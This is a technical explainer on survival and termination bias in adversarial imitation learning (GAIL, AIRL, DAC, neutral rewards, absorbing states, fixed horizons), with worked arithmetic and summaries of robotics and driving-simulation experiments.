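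Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) removed informative episode endings from their experiments in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a year before Kostrikov and colleagues described the bias in GAIL. They wanted human feedback to be the agent's only guidance, and found that termination conditions "encode information about the task" even when the agent can't see the reward. In their simulated-robot tasks, they replaced the ending after a fall with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In Atari games, they hid the loss of a life and the end of a game from the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode. They also covered the score with a black rectangle, because the agent could have read the reward from it.

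The *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes seals, a toolkit of ready-made environments of this kind. The toolkit contains versions of common benchmarks without episode boundaries, displayed scores or other unintended sources of reward information, as well as small diagnostic tasks, including the two EarlyTerm tasks.

The imitation library goes further and stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or its preference-learning method on episodes of varying length. Behavioural cloning is exempt because it learns from single steps and cannot exploit the length of an episode. The developers' main concern is misleading comparisons, like the one in the previous section between GAIL programs whose rewards had opposite signs. Users can override the error, and the documentation lists acceptable reasons, such as studying the bias itself or working on a task where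 the ending condition is trivial and the behaviour is complex. For example, if an episode ends when a robot falls over, the ending leaks little that would help the robot solve a Rubik's cube. The developers still ask users to disclose the leak.

Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the library's algorithms on seals environments, with five training runs for each. Episodes in Ant, Hopper and Walker normally end early after a failure, but in these tests they did not.

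| | Ant | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −356 | −60 | −22 |
| Expert | 2,408 | 2,631 | 2,673 |
| GAIL | 2,126 | 2,671 | 2,643 |
| AIRL | −110 | 2,675 | 722 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1,953 | 2,243 | 2,512 |

GAIL matched the expert on Hopper and Walker and came close on Ant, so it can learn all three tasks without help from early endings. This is the best available evidence that GAIL's success on these robots is mostly real imitation, but it doesn't extend to other methods that researchers have tested only with early endings. AIRL did badly on Ant and Walker, and an incentive to end episodes can't be the cause, since no policy could end one.

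### The cost of fixed horizons

Fixed horizons can slow training. According to the imitation documentation, ending episodes early removes steps where the outcome is already settled, so the agent trains more on steps where its actions matter. With a fixed horizon, a Hopper agent that falls at step 50 of 1,000 spends the remaining 95% of the episode on the ground.

In their 2025 study of reward formulas, Chirra and colleagues fixed episodes at 1,000 steps for the simulated robots. They did not fix the episode length for MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, because doing so "significantly degraded performance". Part of their comparison therefore used environments where the sign of the reward can affect the outcome.

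A fixed episode length can be hard to choose. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) reports that stopping every episode at a fixed step worked very well for a robot arm that stacks objects, but performance was very sensitive to the step chosen, so it needed careful tuning. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) calls it naive to run every episode to the maximum length. In that work, the agent could end an episode with a special "Done" action, which the researchers also added to the end of every demonstration, and training became significantly faster. But the agent still controls the length of the episode, so a reward that is always positive would still favour never choosing "Done".

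Goal tasks present another difficulty, which Dsouza raises about the seals environments. If a robot reaches its goal at step 60 and the episode continues to step 1,000, it is unclear what it should do for the remaining 940 steps. The demonstrations may not help, since an expert usually stops recording once the task is done.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that researchers often force a fixed horizon without justifying it. They advise researchers to explain how any such choice affects which policies count as optimal. Even a reward of zero after the end is an assumption about what people want. A robot that finishes early may be able to do something else useful, which would make the time after the end worth more than zero.

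Deployed tasks do end. The person who asked about the leak on AI Stack Exchange replied that their task could finish well before any imposed limit. Another user suggested a wrapper from seals that extends every episode to a chosen maximum. Robot builders often keep early endings and correct the incentive by hand. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) adds a survival reward so that the robot does not seek an early end at the start of training, and *HuMBLE* (2026) adds a constant positive reward at every step for a similar reason. Both use hand-written rewards for following a reference motion, without a discriminator. Adding a survival bonus is sensible if the designer knows that every early ending is a failure. But the designer supplies the bonus, so a paper on imitation should not credit its effect to the demonstrations.

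Fixed horizons are therefore the better default for comparing algorithms. If they would ruin training or misrepresent the task, the researcher can keep early termination and measure how much it contributes to the imitation score.

### Checks for a practitioner

The first step is to list every way an episode can end. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) names three usual ones: the agent reaches a goal, fails or runs out of steps. The next step is to check whether each ending appears in the demonstrations and whether the agent can cause it. In the corridor, the endings are the dock, the stairs and the 100-step limit. If the endings include both a success and a failure, as they do here, neither a positive nor a negative constant suits the task.

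The next check is whether the code separates true endings from time limits. After a true ending, the value of the next state should be zero, or the learned value of the absorbing state. After a time limit, the code should use the estimated value of the state the agent was in, because the agent could have carried on. For example, with a constant reward of 0.693 and γ = 0.99, the last step before a time limit should have a value of 69.3, but code that treats the limit as a true ending gives it 0.693.

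The reward on an episode's last step is also worth checking, because it varies between environments. In the *SafeExplorer* (2026) experiments, a four-legged "ant" still received its health bonus of 1 on that step, a robot called Go1 received zero, and a half-cheetah received a penalty of 1.

It helps to log the mean reward per step throughout training, keeping the last step of each episode separate. If the reward after the end is zero, a positive mean indicates a risk of survival bias and a negative mean indicates a risk of termination bias. The log can also reveal ordinary bugs. *PhySA* (2026) moved a hand-written reward from one simulated humanoid to another, the Unitree G1. The code gave a bonus for staying above 1.1 metres, but the G1 stands 0.793 metres tall, so it never received the bonus and instead lost 10 points at every step, even when standing perfectly. After a one-line correction,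 the bonus applied 94.1% of the time.

The same check is useful for language models, because a model's own output determines where a text ends. In *Beyond Imitation* (2025), the reward for each token, or piece of text, is based on its log-probability under a model trained on demonstrations. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so shorter texts tend to get higher totals. The method subtracts a baseline to cancel this effect, and removing the baseline often lowered the model's win rate by 10 to 15 points.

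Plotting episode length beside the score, with the expert's average length as a reference line, can help show the bias's effect. Jena and colleagues did this for several grid worlds. With the positive reward, the agents failed the tasks and every episode ran to the time limit. With the negative reward, episodes were short in the tasks with more than one kind of ending, but the success rate was also low. Either curve alone would have been ambiguous, since a short episode can mean quick success or quick failure. In survival tasks, the share of episodes that reach the time limit is also useful. *AGILE* (2026), a training workflow for humanoid robots, uses it to compare ways of discouraging falls. Dividing the score by the episode length can also help. For example, a Hopper agent that scores 1,000 in 1,000 steps is earning little beyond the posture bonus.

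The constant-reward control should use the same learning algorithm, settings, random seeds and number of steps as the real experiment, and its score should appear in the same table. Freezing D at 0.5 works for the positive and negative rewards. The neutral reward is zero at D = 0.5, so a better constant for it is the mean reward per step from the real run, taken once early in training and once late in case its sign changes. If the control scores close to the full method, the demonstrations contribute little to the score. If the control scores poorly, the bias may still be present, as Dsouza's experience suggests. A second run of the full method with early endings switched off will show whether it works without them.

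## Does learning a reward for the state after the end remove the bias?

With an ideal discriminator, learning a reward for the absorbing state removes the bias. The agent then receives a reward at every step, even after the episode has ended, so it gains nothing merely by continuing or stopping. With real discriminators and training data, the correction can come late and can reward the wrong kind of ending.

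Kostrikov and colleagues introduced this remedy in 2018 in an algorithm called Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC). The idea seems to be theirs. AIRL, which Fu and colleagues published a year earlier, has no step for absorbing states, and the DAC paper lists it among the methods that implicitly give those states zero reward.

### How DAC works

DAC turns the absorbing state from a mathematical convention into an entry in the training data. A simulated robot's state is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. DAC adds one more number to the list, an indicator that is 0 in every ordinary state. In the absorbing state the indicator is 1 and all the other numbers are 0. Training then runs as follows:

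1. Take each expert recording that finishes in a terminal state. Redirect its last transition so that it leads to the absorbing state, and append one transition from the absorbing state to itself. This is called wrapping.
2. Run the current policy for an episode, wrap the episode in the same way, and add it to a replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experience.
3. Draw equal numbers of transitions from the buffer and from the expert recordings, and train the discriminator to tell them apart. Some of these transitions start in the absorbing state, so the discriminator learns a D for that state too.
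4. Draw more transitions from the buffer and compute their rewards with the latest discriminator. The absorbing state's reward, r_a, comes from the same formula as every other reward.
5. Update the policy with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that can learn from old experience, and return to step 2.

DAC uses a replay buffer to reduce the practice required, not to remove the bias. The original GAIL needs millions of steps because it discards its experience after each update. By reusing old experience, DAC cut the practice required by an average factor of 10. Strictly, the discriminator's training should weight each old transition to correct for the change in policy since the agent recorded it. Kostrikov and colleagues left these weights out because they are hard to estimate, and found that the algorithm worked well without them.

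TD3 also trains a network that estimates values. In ordinary code, the value after a terminal state is fixed at zero. In DAC, the network learns it from the appended transition, which says that the absorbing state is worth r_a now plus γ times its own value. The only number that satisfies this is r_a/(1 − γ). An agent that earns r at its last real step therefore has a final return of

r + γr_a/(1 − γ).

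With γ = 0.99, this is the last step's own reward plus 99 times r_a.

The algorithm printed in the DAC paper computes rewards as log D − log(1 − D), which is the neutral reward. DAC therefore combines two remedies, the neutral reward and a learned reward for the absorbing state, so a good result for DAC doesn't show how much the absorbing state contributed.

### Why the learned reward corrects itself

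Once an absorbing state follows every ending, all episodes last forever and so have the same length. With equal lengths, all three reward formulas lead towards the expert's occupancy measure. If the policy already matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, including in the absorbing state. The positive formula then gives a reward of 0.693 at every step, before and after the end, and the negative formula gives -0.693, so ending sooner or later makes no difference under either.

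When the policy doesn't match the expert, the absorbing reward also pushes it toward the expert's episode length. Kostrikov and colleagues do not work this out, but it follows from the definition of the occupancy measure. A policy that ends its episodes after T steps spends a share γ^T of its discounted time in the absorbing state. With γ = 0.99, an expert that ends at step 10 has a share of 0.904, and a policy that ends at step 50 has a share of 0.605. The ideal logit for the absorbing state is then log(0.904/0.605), or about 0.40, so the neutral reward gives the slow policy a positive reward for finishing. If the policy ends at step 3 instead, its share is 0.970 and the logit is about −0.07, so it is penalized for finishing too soon. The logit is about 0.01 times the number of steps by which the policy ends later than the expert, and is negative if the policy ends earlier.

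DAC's actual numbers differ because it stores one absorbing transition per episode instead of an endless series, and it samples transitions without discounting. The absorbing state therefore makes up 1 in 11 of the expert's transitions and 1 in 51 of the slow policy's.

| Policy ends at step | Ideal r_a, with discounting | r_a from one stored transition per episode | 99 × r_a, ideal | 99 × r_a, stored |
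|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.07 | −1.01 | −7.0 | −100 |
| 10, like the expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 1.53 | 39.8 | 152 |

Both versions have the right sign and are zero when the policy ends at the same step as the expert, but the stored version is about four times as strong as the other for the slow policy and about fourteen times as strong for the hasty one.

The correction also fixes the three-state example, in which the positive reward made a loop worth more than the expert's path. If the policy again loops once and the discounted visit counts include the absorbing state, the ideal positive reward is now 0.409 for the move from 1 to 2, zero for the move back, and 0.703 for the move to the goal and for every step after the end.

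| Path | Return with zero after the end | Return with r_a after the end |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, two steps | 1.78 | 70.03 |
| One loop, four steps | 2.44 | 69.05 |

The move back still carries no penalty. But the two steps of the loop earn the agent 0 and 0.409, whereas each step would have earned 0.703 after the end, so the detour no longer increases the agent's total reward.

The replay buffer is one of two features of DAC that can delay the correction, because it holds old episodes as well as new ones. Suppose it contains 100 episodes of 50 steps, followed by 100 episodes of 3 steps from a policy that has started to end too soon. The absorbing state makes up 200 of the 5,500 stored transitions, or 3.6%, but still 9.1% of the expert's transitions. The logit is therefore 0.92, and the agent is still rewarded for ending episodes that are already too short.

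The other is exploration. DAC updates the policy only with transitions from the agent's own buffer. If the agent never reaches a terminal state, the buffer contains no absorbing transitions, and the value network never learns the value of finishing. Even if the discriminator rates the absorbing state very highly, this can't affect the agent's behaviour until the agent ends an episode by chance.

### The robot-arm and AIRL experiments

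Kostrikov and colleagues tested DAC on two goal tasks with a simulated Kuka robot arm and three blocks on a table. In the first, the arm had to reach a specified block in as few steps as possible. In the second, it had to push one block until it was next to another. The demonstrations came from people who wore a virtual-reality headset and steered the gripper with a hand controller, so they were noisy and not always efficient.

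The agent trained on 600 complete human demonstrations with the positive reward and no absorbing-state handling failed completely, while DAC learned the tasks quickly. The failure is consistent with survival bias. DAC's success is harder to interpret because, if DAC used the neutral reward, as its printed algorithm does, the two agents differed in their reward formula as well as in their handling of absorbing states.

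Kostrikov and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison using AIRL. They combined its discriminator with TD3 and trained the combination with and without a learned absorbing reward. Early in training, the discriminator can easily recognise an untrained policy, so AIRL's neutral reward function gives mostly negative rewards, which create termination bias. The researchers conclude that this reward function also needs proper handling of absorbing states. They report the results as learning curves, without a table of scores.

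These experiments don't test the case that matters most for the corridor robot, where some episodes end in success and others in failure. Jena and colleagues raised this as one of three objections to DAC in 2020. They also objected that DAC requires changes to the environment and that it may learn more slowly.

### One absorbing state for success and failure

In the corridor, docking and falling down the stairs lead to the same absorbing state, a list of zeros with the indicator set to 1, so the robot receives the same reward r_a after either ending. Jena and colleagues argue that if much of the expected reward comes from the absorbing state, the agent may not distinguish the expert's behaviour from other behaviour that also ends the episode.

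The discriminator still scores the last real action. If D for stepping onto the stairs is 0.01, the neutral reward for that step is −4.6. Whether this keeps the robot off the stairs depends on the size of r_a. Suppose the dock is ten steps to the right, the stairs are one step to the left, and D is 0.5 for every step to the right. The policy has been taking 50 steps to finish, so r_a is positive.

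With the ideal r_a of 0.40, the rewards after the end are worth 39.8 to a robot that falls at once and 36.4 to a robot that docks, because the docking robot receives them nine steps later. Falling therefore gains 3.4 from the earlier rewards but loses 4.6 to the penalty, so docking is better.

With the stored r_a of 1.53, falling at once returns 147.3 and docking returns 138.7. The robot does better on the stairs, even though the discriminator is 99% sure that the expert would not go there. For docking to win, D for the fall would have to be below about two in a million. (These figures are simple arithmetic and do not come from an experiment.)

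The objection is therefore sound, but it describes a problem during training more than a permanent one. A robot that keeps falling at the first step soon has much shorter episodes than the expert. Once these episodes dominate the buffer, r_a becomes negative and no longer encourages falling. If the robot is in the absorbing state exactly as often as the expert, r_a is zero under the neutral reward, and the low reward that the discriminator gives the fall itself discourages falling. Jena and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they suggest that matching the time spent in the absorbing state is enough to make the two endings look alike. However, r_a depends on how often and how soon episodes end, not on how they end, so the agent can spend a long time practising the wrong ending. In Jena and colleagues' grid worlds with several kinds of ending, DAC did worse than the neutral reward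 on its own, which is consistent with this happening often.

One possible fix is to give each kind of ending its own absorbing state, for example with one indicator for docking and another for falling. The expert's recordings would contain only docking, so the discriminator could reward docking and penalise falling at every step afterwards. The programmer would have to label the endings as different but not say which was good. Another option is to keep the robot's last position in the absorbing state instead of replacing it with zeros. Neither Kostrikov and colleagues nor Jena and colleagues tried either option, so there is no evidence yet on how well they work.

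### What has to be wrapped

Jena and colleagues also object that DAC's software wraps the environment to add the absorbing state. That may be impossible if the programmer can't alter the environment, as with a fixed software interface or a real robot.

This is the weakest of the three objections. The printed algorithm wraps a finished episode by editing its stored transitions, so the environment does not need to change. The programmer only needs to know why the episode ended.

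The expert's recordings can be a bigger obstacle, because they must include the endings. People may stop recording just before the task is complete, or cut long recordings into short pieces. *RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) trained a drone to fly between obstacles and lists broken expert trajectories among the limitations of its data. It did not use DAC, but such gaps could reverse DAC's correction. If the recordings contain no endings, the absorbing state appears only in the agent's data, so the discriminator gives it a very low D. This penalises the agent for finishing, although the expert always finished.

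The opposite mistake is to wrap an episode that a time limit cut off. DAC wraps an episode only if its last state is terminal. Suppose the expert on Hopper stays upright for the full 1,000 steps. Its recordings should contain no absorbing state, so that the discriminator can distinguish any fall from the expert's behavior. If a programmer wraps them by mistake, every recording appears to end in the same absorbing state as a fall. An agent that falls at step 900 then has an absorbing logit of log(901/1,001), or about −0.1. This barely penalizes the fall, because the agent's episodes end nearly as rarely as the expert's.

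A wrapped time limit also makes the value estimates inconsistent. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo and colleagues (2018) point out that an agent that doesn't observe the elapsed time can't tell a state at step 10 from the same state at step 999. If the code treats the limit as a true ending, the same state sometimes leads to another step and sometimes to the end, for no reason the agent can observe, so its value estimate becomes an average of the two outcomes.

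When an episode reaches its time limit, DAC follows the usual rule and still uses the estimated value of the next state. Pardo and colleagues used this rule to train an agent on Hopper with episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

The rule applies when the limit is only a convenience for training. If the task itself has a deadline, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the remaining time to the state. With this addition, their Hopper agent learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance. In such a task, running out of time is a real ending, so a programmer using DAC would have reason to wrap it.

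### Speed and stability

Jena and colleagues' third objection is that DAC has more to learn than GAIL, since it must also match how often the expert is in the absorbing state. They consider the published comparison unfair because DAC reused old experience and the GAIL baseline did not. They therefore built a version of DAC that learns only from fresh experience, and it needed more experience than GAIL in their grid worlds.

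Both results can be true, because reusing experience greatly reduces the practice needed, while learning the absorbing reward may add some back. The evidence for the second claim comes from small grid worlds and three random seeds, and Jena and colleagues suggest unstable learning of the absorbing reward only as a possible cause.

A plausible cause of the delay is that the value network reaches r_a/(1 − γ) by repeatedly adding r_a to γ times its previous estimate. With γ = 0.99, an estimate that starts at zero takes 69 exact updates to get halfway. Real updates are partial, and r_a keeps changing while the discriminator learns.

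Kostrikov and colleagues tried skipping the repeated updates and putting r_a/(1 − γ) directly into the final return, but found this "much less stable". They do not explain why, but a likely reason is that r_a is multiplied by 99. If the discriminator's estimate of r_a jumps by 0.1 between two updates, the target for the last step jumps by 9.9 at once. With repeated updates, the value network adjusts gradually, and a brief error in r_a may disappear before it has much effect.

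### Fixed values for the end of an episode

If the problem with the shortcut is that r_a keeps changing, the shortcut should work better when r_a is constant. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) uses it with a constant r_a. The method belongs to a family that has no separate discriminator and instead learns a Q-function, which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state, and infers the reward from it. If Q(s,a) is the value of an action and V(s′) is the value of the state it leads to, the reward must be Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

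IQ-Learn, the 2021 method that LS-IQ builds on, sets V(s′) to zero when s′ is terminal, the same hidden convention as in GAIL. Al-Hafez and colleagues show that, with the form of regularisation that IQ-Learn uses in practice, training amounts to giving every expert step one fixed reward and every policy step another, +2 and −2 with their settings. They reason that the absorbing state should have the same rewards, +2 per step after an expert episode ends and −2 per step after a policy episode ends. With γ = 0.99, the target for the last step then becomes +200 or −200, instead of +2 or −2 under the zero convention.

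The researchers tested the change on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot whose episodes end when it falls. The agent learned the task with the new targets, but some training runs failed without them. In those failed runs, the Q-function gave ordinary steps about the same value as steps that ended an episode, or a lower one, so the agent had no reason to stay up. These value estimates show termination bias directly, and the test is cleaner evidence than the Kuka experiment because only the treatment of endings changed.

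But the evidence is narrow. Al-Hafez and colleagues chose Humanoid because Hopper and Walker were too easy to reveal the effect, and episodes with two other robots rarely or never ended early. They also suggest that the same bias explains why one version of IQ-Learn did badly on Hopper and Walker. That explanation is doubtful if correcting the bias makes no visible difference on those two robots.

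LS-IQ has another advantage, which its designers do not discuss, because its targets apply to the last real state and action rather than to one absorbing state that all endings share. If the expert and the policy both take the same last step, the Q-function settles on a weighted average of +200 and −200. In the corridor, the target for the step onto the dock would be zero once the robot docked as often as the expert, while the target for the step down the stairs would be −200, because only the robot takes it. In principle, this answers the objection that success and failure look the same.

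A neural network can still confuse the two if the last states look similar. The *RAPID* drone may be an example. Its episodes ended when it reached the goal or hit an obstacle. Kim and colleagues first used the LS-IQ values of +2 and −2, but found training unstable because the drone received high rewards for terminal states even when it was dangerously close to obstacles, so they changed the +2 to 0 and kept the −2. They also used the direct formula for the value after the end and report that it was more stable than repeated updates, the reverse of what Kostrikov and colleagues found. The two findings are compatible, since the drone's absorbing rewards were constants and DAC's came from a changing discriminator.

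In the densest simulated forest, with the goal 60 metres away, the *RAPID* drone flew 40.2 metres on average and an LS-IQ drone flew 19.4. In the sparsest forest, they flew 64.1 and 40.4 metres. But the drones differed in both their reward values and how those values were computed, so the comparison can't show which difference helped. The LS-IQ drone used repeated updates, although Al-Hafez and colleagues describe the direct formula as part of LS-IQ.

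Changing +2 to 0 also has a drawback. For a drone that copied the expert perfectly, the target for the last step would be the average of 0 and −200, or about −100, whereas the original values give zero. The drone therefore has an incentive not to end its flight, even at the goal. This is a survival bias that the designers have reintroduced by hand, though it may be worth accepting when most endings are crashes.

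In robot manipulation the problem is the opposite, because episodes usually end in success. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) notes that positive learned rewards can keep a robot from ever completing such a task. The paper's remedy is to shift the reward until it is always negative, without changing the absorbing state.

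## What does a neutral reward fix, and when does it stop being neutral?

The neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D), is zero when the discriminator can't distinguish the policy from the expert. At that point the agent gains nothing by prolonging an episode or by ending it. For most of training, however, the discriminator can distinguish them, and the average reward is negative. An agent that can't yet copy the expert may then get the highest return by ending the episode early, as it would under a reward that is always negative.

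### The proposal

At a NeurIPS workshop in December 2020, Jena and colleagues proposed neutral reward functions to fix reward bias. They define a reward function as neutral if it can take any real value, positive or negative.

The formula came from AIRL, three years earlier, and others had already connected it with bias. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, called it an "unbiased imitation reward" and objected that the alternatives act as a survival bonus or a per-step penalty. Their agents had an easier problem because each one imitated its own best past episodes, which it could evidently reproduce, and also kept the ordinary reward from the environment. Jena and colleagues then stated the argument about bias as two short proofs and tested the formula on tasks with several kinds of ending.

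### Two proofs with a perfect discriminator

The proofs use the same oracle discriminator as the argument against the positive reward. The agent now earns +R for an expert action and −R for any other, equal amounts because the logit is symmetric about D = 0.5. As before, the expert finishes in p steps and earns

R(1 − γ^p)/(1 − γ).

The proof about looping uses the same rival as before, which copies the expert for p − 1 steps and then alternates for ever between wrong and expert actions. It earns

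R(1 − γ^(p−1))/(1 − γ) − Rγ^(p−1)/(1 + γ).

The expert and the looping agent earn the same reward over the first p − 1 steps. The expert then collects one more positive reward, while the looping agent's remaining rewards sum to a negative number. Looping therefore earns less at every γ, whereas under the positive reward it earns more from γ = 0.618 upwards.

Making one detour and then finishing earns the agent more than looping forever, which the proof treats as the best alternative to finishing at once. The detour earns −R, then γR, then γ²R, which totals 0.97R when γ = 0.99. Finishing at once earns R, so the conclusion still holds, but the margin is only 3% of R.

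To show that the agent has no reason to quit, Jena and colleagues take one that copies the expert for p − 1 steps and then ends the episode with a wrong action. It earns

R(1 − γ^(p−1))/(1 − γ) − Rγ^(p−1),

which is 2Rγ^(p−1) less than the expert earns. For a five-step task with γ = 0.99, the difference is 1.92R. Quitting even sooner costs more, because the agent also gives up some of the positive rewards along the way.

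Both results depend on the discriminator being able to detect a wrong action, but some versions of adversarial imitation learning give it only states. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the expert visits cells 3 and 4 in the proportions 0.526 and 0.474. A robot that paces between those two cells forever visits them in the same proportions, so a discriminator that receives only the cell number settles at D = 0.5 for both robots. Docking and pacing then both earn zero under the neutral reward, which gives the robot no incentive to dock. Ghasemipour and colleagues warn more generally that two different policies can easily have identical patterns of state visits. The positive reward would be worse, since pacing would earn 6.9 and docking 1.3. Learning a reward for the absorbing state, as DAC does, would solve the problem, because only the expert reaches that state.

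### Where the reward is zero

When an untrained discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, the neutral reward is zero at every step, so episode length does not affect the agent's return. The same holds at the end of training if the policy comes to match the expert and D returns to 0.5. At both points, the positive reward is still 0.693 per step and the negative reward is −0.693, so unlike the neutral reward, they give even a policy that already imitates perfectly an incentive to change the length of its episodes.

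Real networks start near 0.5, not exactly at it, and their small random outputs can have the same sign almost everywhere. This creates a slight incentive to stay or to leave, which may be harmless if the discriminator learns quickly. But in the preference-learning runs on the two EarlyTerm tasks, the sign of a random initial reward was enough to determine whether the agent stayed.

AIRL's own discriminator starts further from neutral. Its reward is f(s,a) − log π(a|s), and the learned part f is close to zero before training, so the initial reward is roughly −log π(a|s). For a corridor robot that goes left or right with equal probability, this is log 2, or 0.693, at every step, the same reward that the positive formula gives when D is 0.5. With continuous actions, π is a probability density and can be larger than one, so the initial reward can have either sign. Fu and colleagues prove that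 D reaches 0.5 everywhere once the policy matches the expert, so the reward becomes neutral by the end of training.

Orsini and colleagues tested this term as an optional addition to an ordinary discriminator and found that it significantly hurt performance, though they don't attribute the harm to bias. Whatever the cause, the plain logit is the safer choice for a reader who wants a reward that starts neutral.

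### The mean reward between the two zeros

What happens between these points follows from a short calculation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy to the expert is

KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = Σ ρ_π log(ρ_π / ρ_E),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs, and ρ_π and ρ_E are the policy's and the expert's shares of visits. Like any divergence, it is positive until the two sets of shares agree. Since the ideal logit is log(ρ_E / ρ_π), the neutral reward averaged over the policy's own visits is

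Σ ρ_π log(ρ_E / ρ_π) = −KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E).

Ghasemipour and colleagues use this identity to show that AIRL minimises the divergence. The identity also implies that the mean neutral reward on the policy's own data is negative until the policy matches the expert.

The corridor shows how far below. The next table follows a robot that gradually learns to go right, with γ = 0.9. For moves that the expert never makes, the table again uses D = 0.01 in place of the ideal 0. (These figures are arithmetic and do not come from an experiment.)

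| Robot's chance of stepping right | Share of its steps that the expert also takes | Mean positive reward | Mean negative reward | Mean neutral reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 0.49 | −2.98 | −2.50 |
| 90% | 86% | 0.66 | −1.19 | −0.52 |
| 99% | 98.5% | 0.69 | −0.74 | −0.05 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |

At the start of training, the neutral reward is much closer to the negative reward than to zero. An untrained policy mostly produces steps that the discriminator confidently rejects. The positive reward is almost zero for these steps, as Chirra and colleagues point out, so the neutral and negative rewards are nearly equal.

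With episodes of a fixed length T, the expected return is T times the mean reward, as Ghasemipour and colleagues show, so the agent can raise it only by imitating better. If the agent can end the episode, the multiplier is no longer fixed. With an ideal discriminator and discounting, the policy's return is

−L · KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E),

where L is the discounted length of its episodes. L is 3.19 for the untrained corridor robot, so its return is about −8.0. The agent can bring this number closer to zero by reducing the divergence or by reducing L, and only the first of these is imitation.

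However, a negative mean does not force the agent to quit. The untrained corridor robot still does best by going right twice, which earns 0.69 + 0.9 × 1.39, or 1.94. Going left twice to the stairs earns −8.7. Random wandering leads the robot to the dock often enough for it to learn that going right is better. Quitting becomes a danger in tasks where random behaviour often reaches an exit but rarely includes the steps that earn a positive reward.

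### Reports of the early drift

Kostrikov and colleagues warned of this early drift in 2018, two years before the neutral-reward paper. They expected the worst results, including unstable training, in environments with a survival bonus. Similarly, Wang and Li argue that the negative reward's penalty at every step cuts short the extra exploration that survival tasks need early in training. Jena and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as the only earlier work to address reward bias explicitly, but their proofs don't resolve Kostrikov and colleagues' concern about the neutral formula.

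The problem still appeared in 2025, when Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues used AIRL to train a model of human driving on recordings of 36,279 vehicles at 11 locations (*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*). In their simulator, a vehicle disappears when it succeeds by reaching the end of its route or fails by leaving the track or colliding. With the original AIRL reward, the mean reward was negative and the vehicles left the track immediately.

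The incentive can be strong in their settings, where each simulation lasts 50 steps and γ = 0.95. A vehicle that loses R at every step loses a discounted total of 18.5R if it stays on the road, but only R if it can leave after one step. The researchers stopped the behaviour by adding 5 to the reward at every step. They mention the failure only to explain that change, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. But the KL identity predicts this failure, and it occurred in a task that should suit the neutral reward, since neither always staying nor always leaving is right.

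### The novice that the proofs leave out

Both proofs compare the expert with an agent that can already copy it for p − 1 steps. Such an agent has earned every positive reward except the last, so quitting would be a mistake. The proofs do not cover an agent that is still far from the expert's path, as agents usually are at the start of training.

Take a novice that must make ten wrong steps before it can join a five-step expert path. An exit is one wrong step away. The oracle discriminator still gives −R for each wrong step and +R for each expert step. With γ = 0.99, the novice's options are:

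- carry on and complete the task: −9.56R for the ten wrong steps and +4.43R for the five good ones, or about −5.1R in all
- quit at once: −R

Quitting is better by about 4.1R, even though the discriminator makes no mistakes and the novice would finish the task if it carried on. This example, too, is arithmetic and not from the paper. If the novice were only five wrong steps from the path, carrying on would return −0.24R and would be better than quitting. At six wrong steps, carrying on returns −1.24R and quitting is better. The choice also depends on how far away the exit is. For the novice ten steps from the path, quitting is still better if the exit is five wrong steps away, but not if it is six.

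A longer expert path helps because it contains more positive rewards. Ten wrong steps are worth taking if at least ten good ones follow. On Hopper, the expert hops for up to 1,000 steps, so continuing should earn far more than falling early. But a beginner that has never hopped like the expert has not experienced those positive rewards, and its value network has been trained only on penalties. If each step earns −R, falling at step 10 gives a discounted return of −9.6R, and falling at step 20 gives −18.2R. Staying up longer therefore lowers the agent's return unless the extra steps also resemble the expert's, whereas under the positive reward every extra step would raise it.

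Returning to the expert's path doesn't necessarily become more rewarding relative to quitting as the agent improves. Once the policy regularly follows that path, D there falls towards 0.5 and the reward for each good step falls towards zero. If the agent then ends up ten wrong steps off course, returning earns −9.56R, with almost no reward on the path to offset it, while quitting still earns −R.

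Real discriminators don't give every wrong step the same logit, which weakens this result. If falling down the stairs has a D of 0.01 and each step back towards the path has a D of 0.4, the fall gets a reward of −4.6 and each step towards the path gets −0.41. Without discounting, returning to the path is then better than falling as long as it takes no more than eleven steps. How well the neutral reward works for a beginner depends on whether the discriminator rates a clumsy recovery much higher than a disaster. Neither the formula nor the proofs guarantee that it will, particularly if the expert never makes a mistake and the demonstrations contain no recoveries.

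### What can weaken or delay the drift

A weak discriminator keeps D closer to 0.5 and so gives smaller penalties. But scaling all rewards by the same positive factor never changes which policy is best. For example, if every logit is half as large, the novice chooses between −2.6R and −0.5R, and quitting is still better.

*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann et al., 2025) reports that weaker discriminators gave higher rewards, while stronger ones gave lower rewards and less incentive to avoid a crash. But these rewards included a fixed positive constant that the researchers had added. If the logits shrink, the constant makes up more of the total reward, which changes the balance between continuing the episode and ending it. Without the constant, a uniformly weaker discriminator would not have changed that balance.

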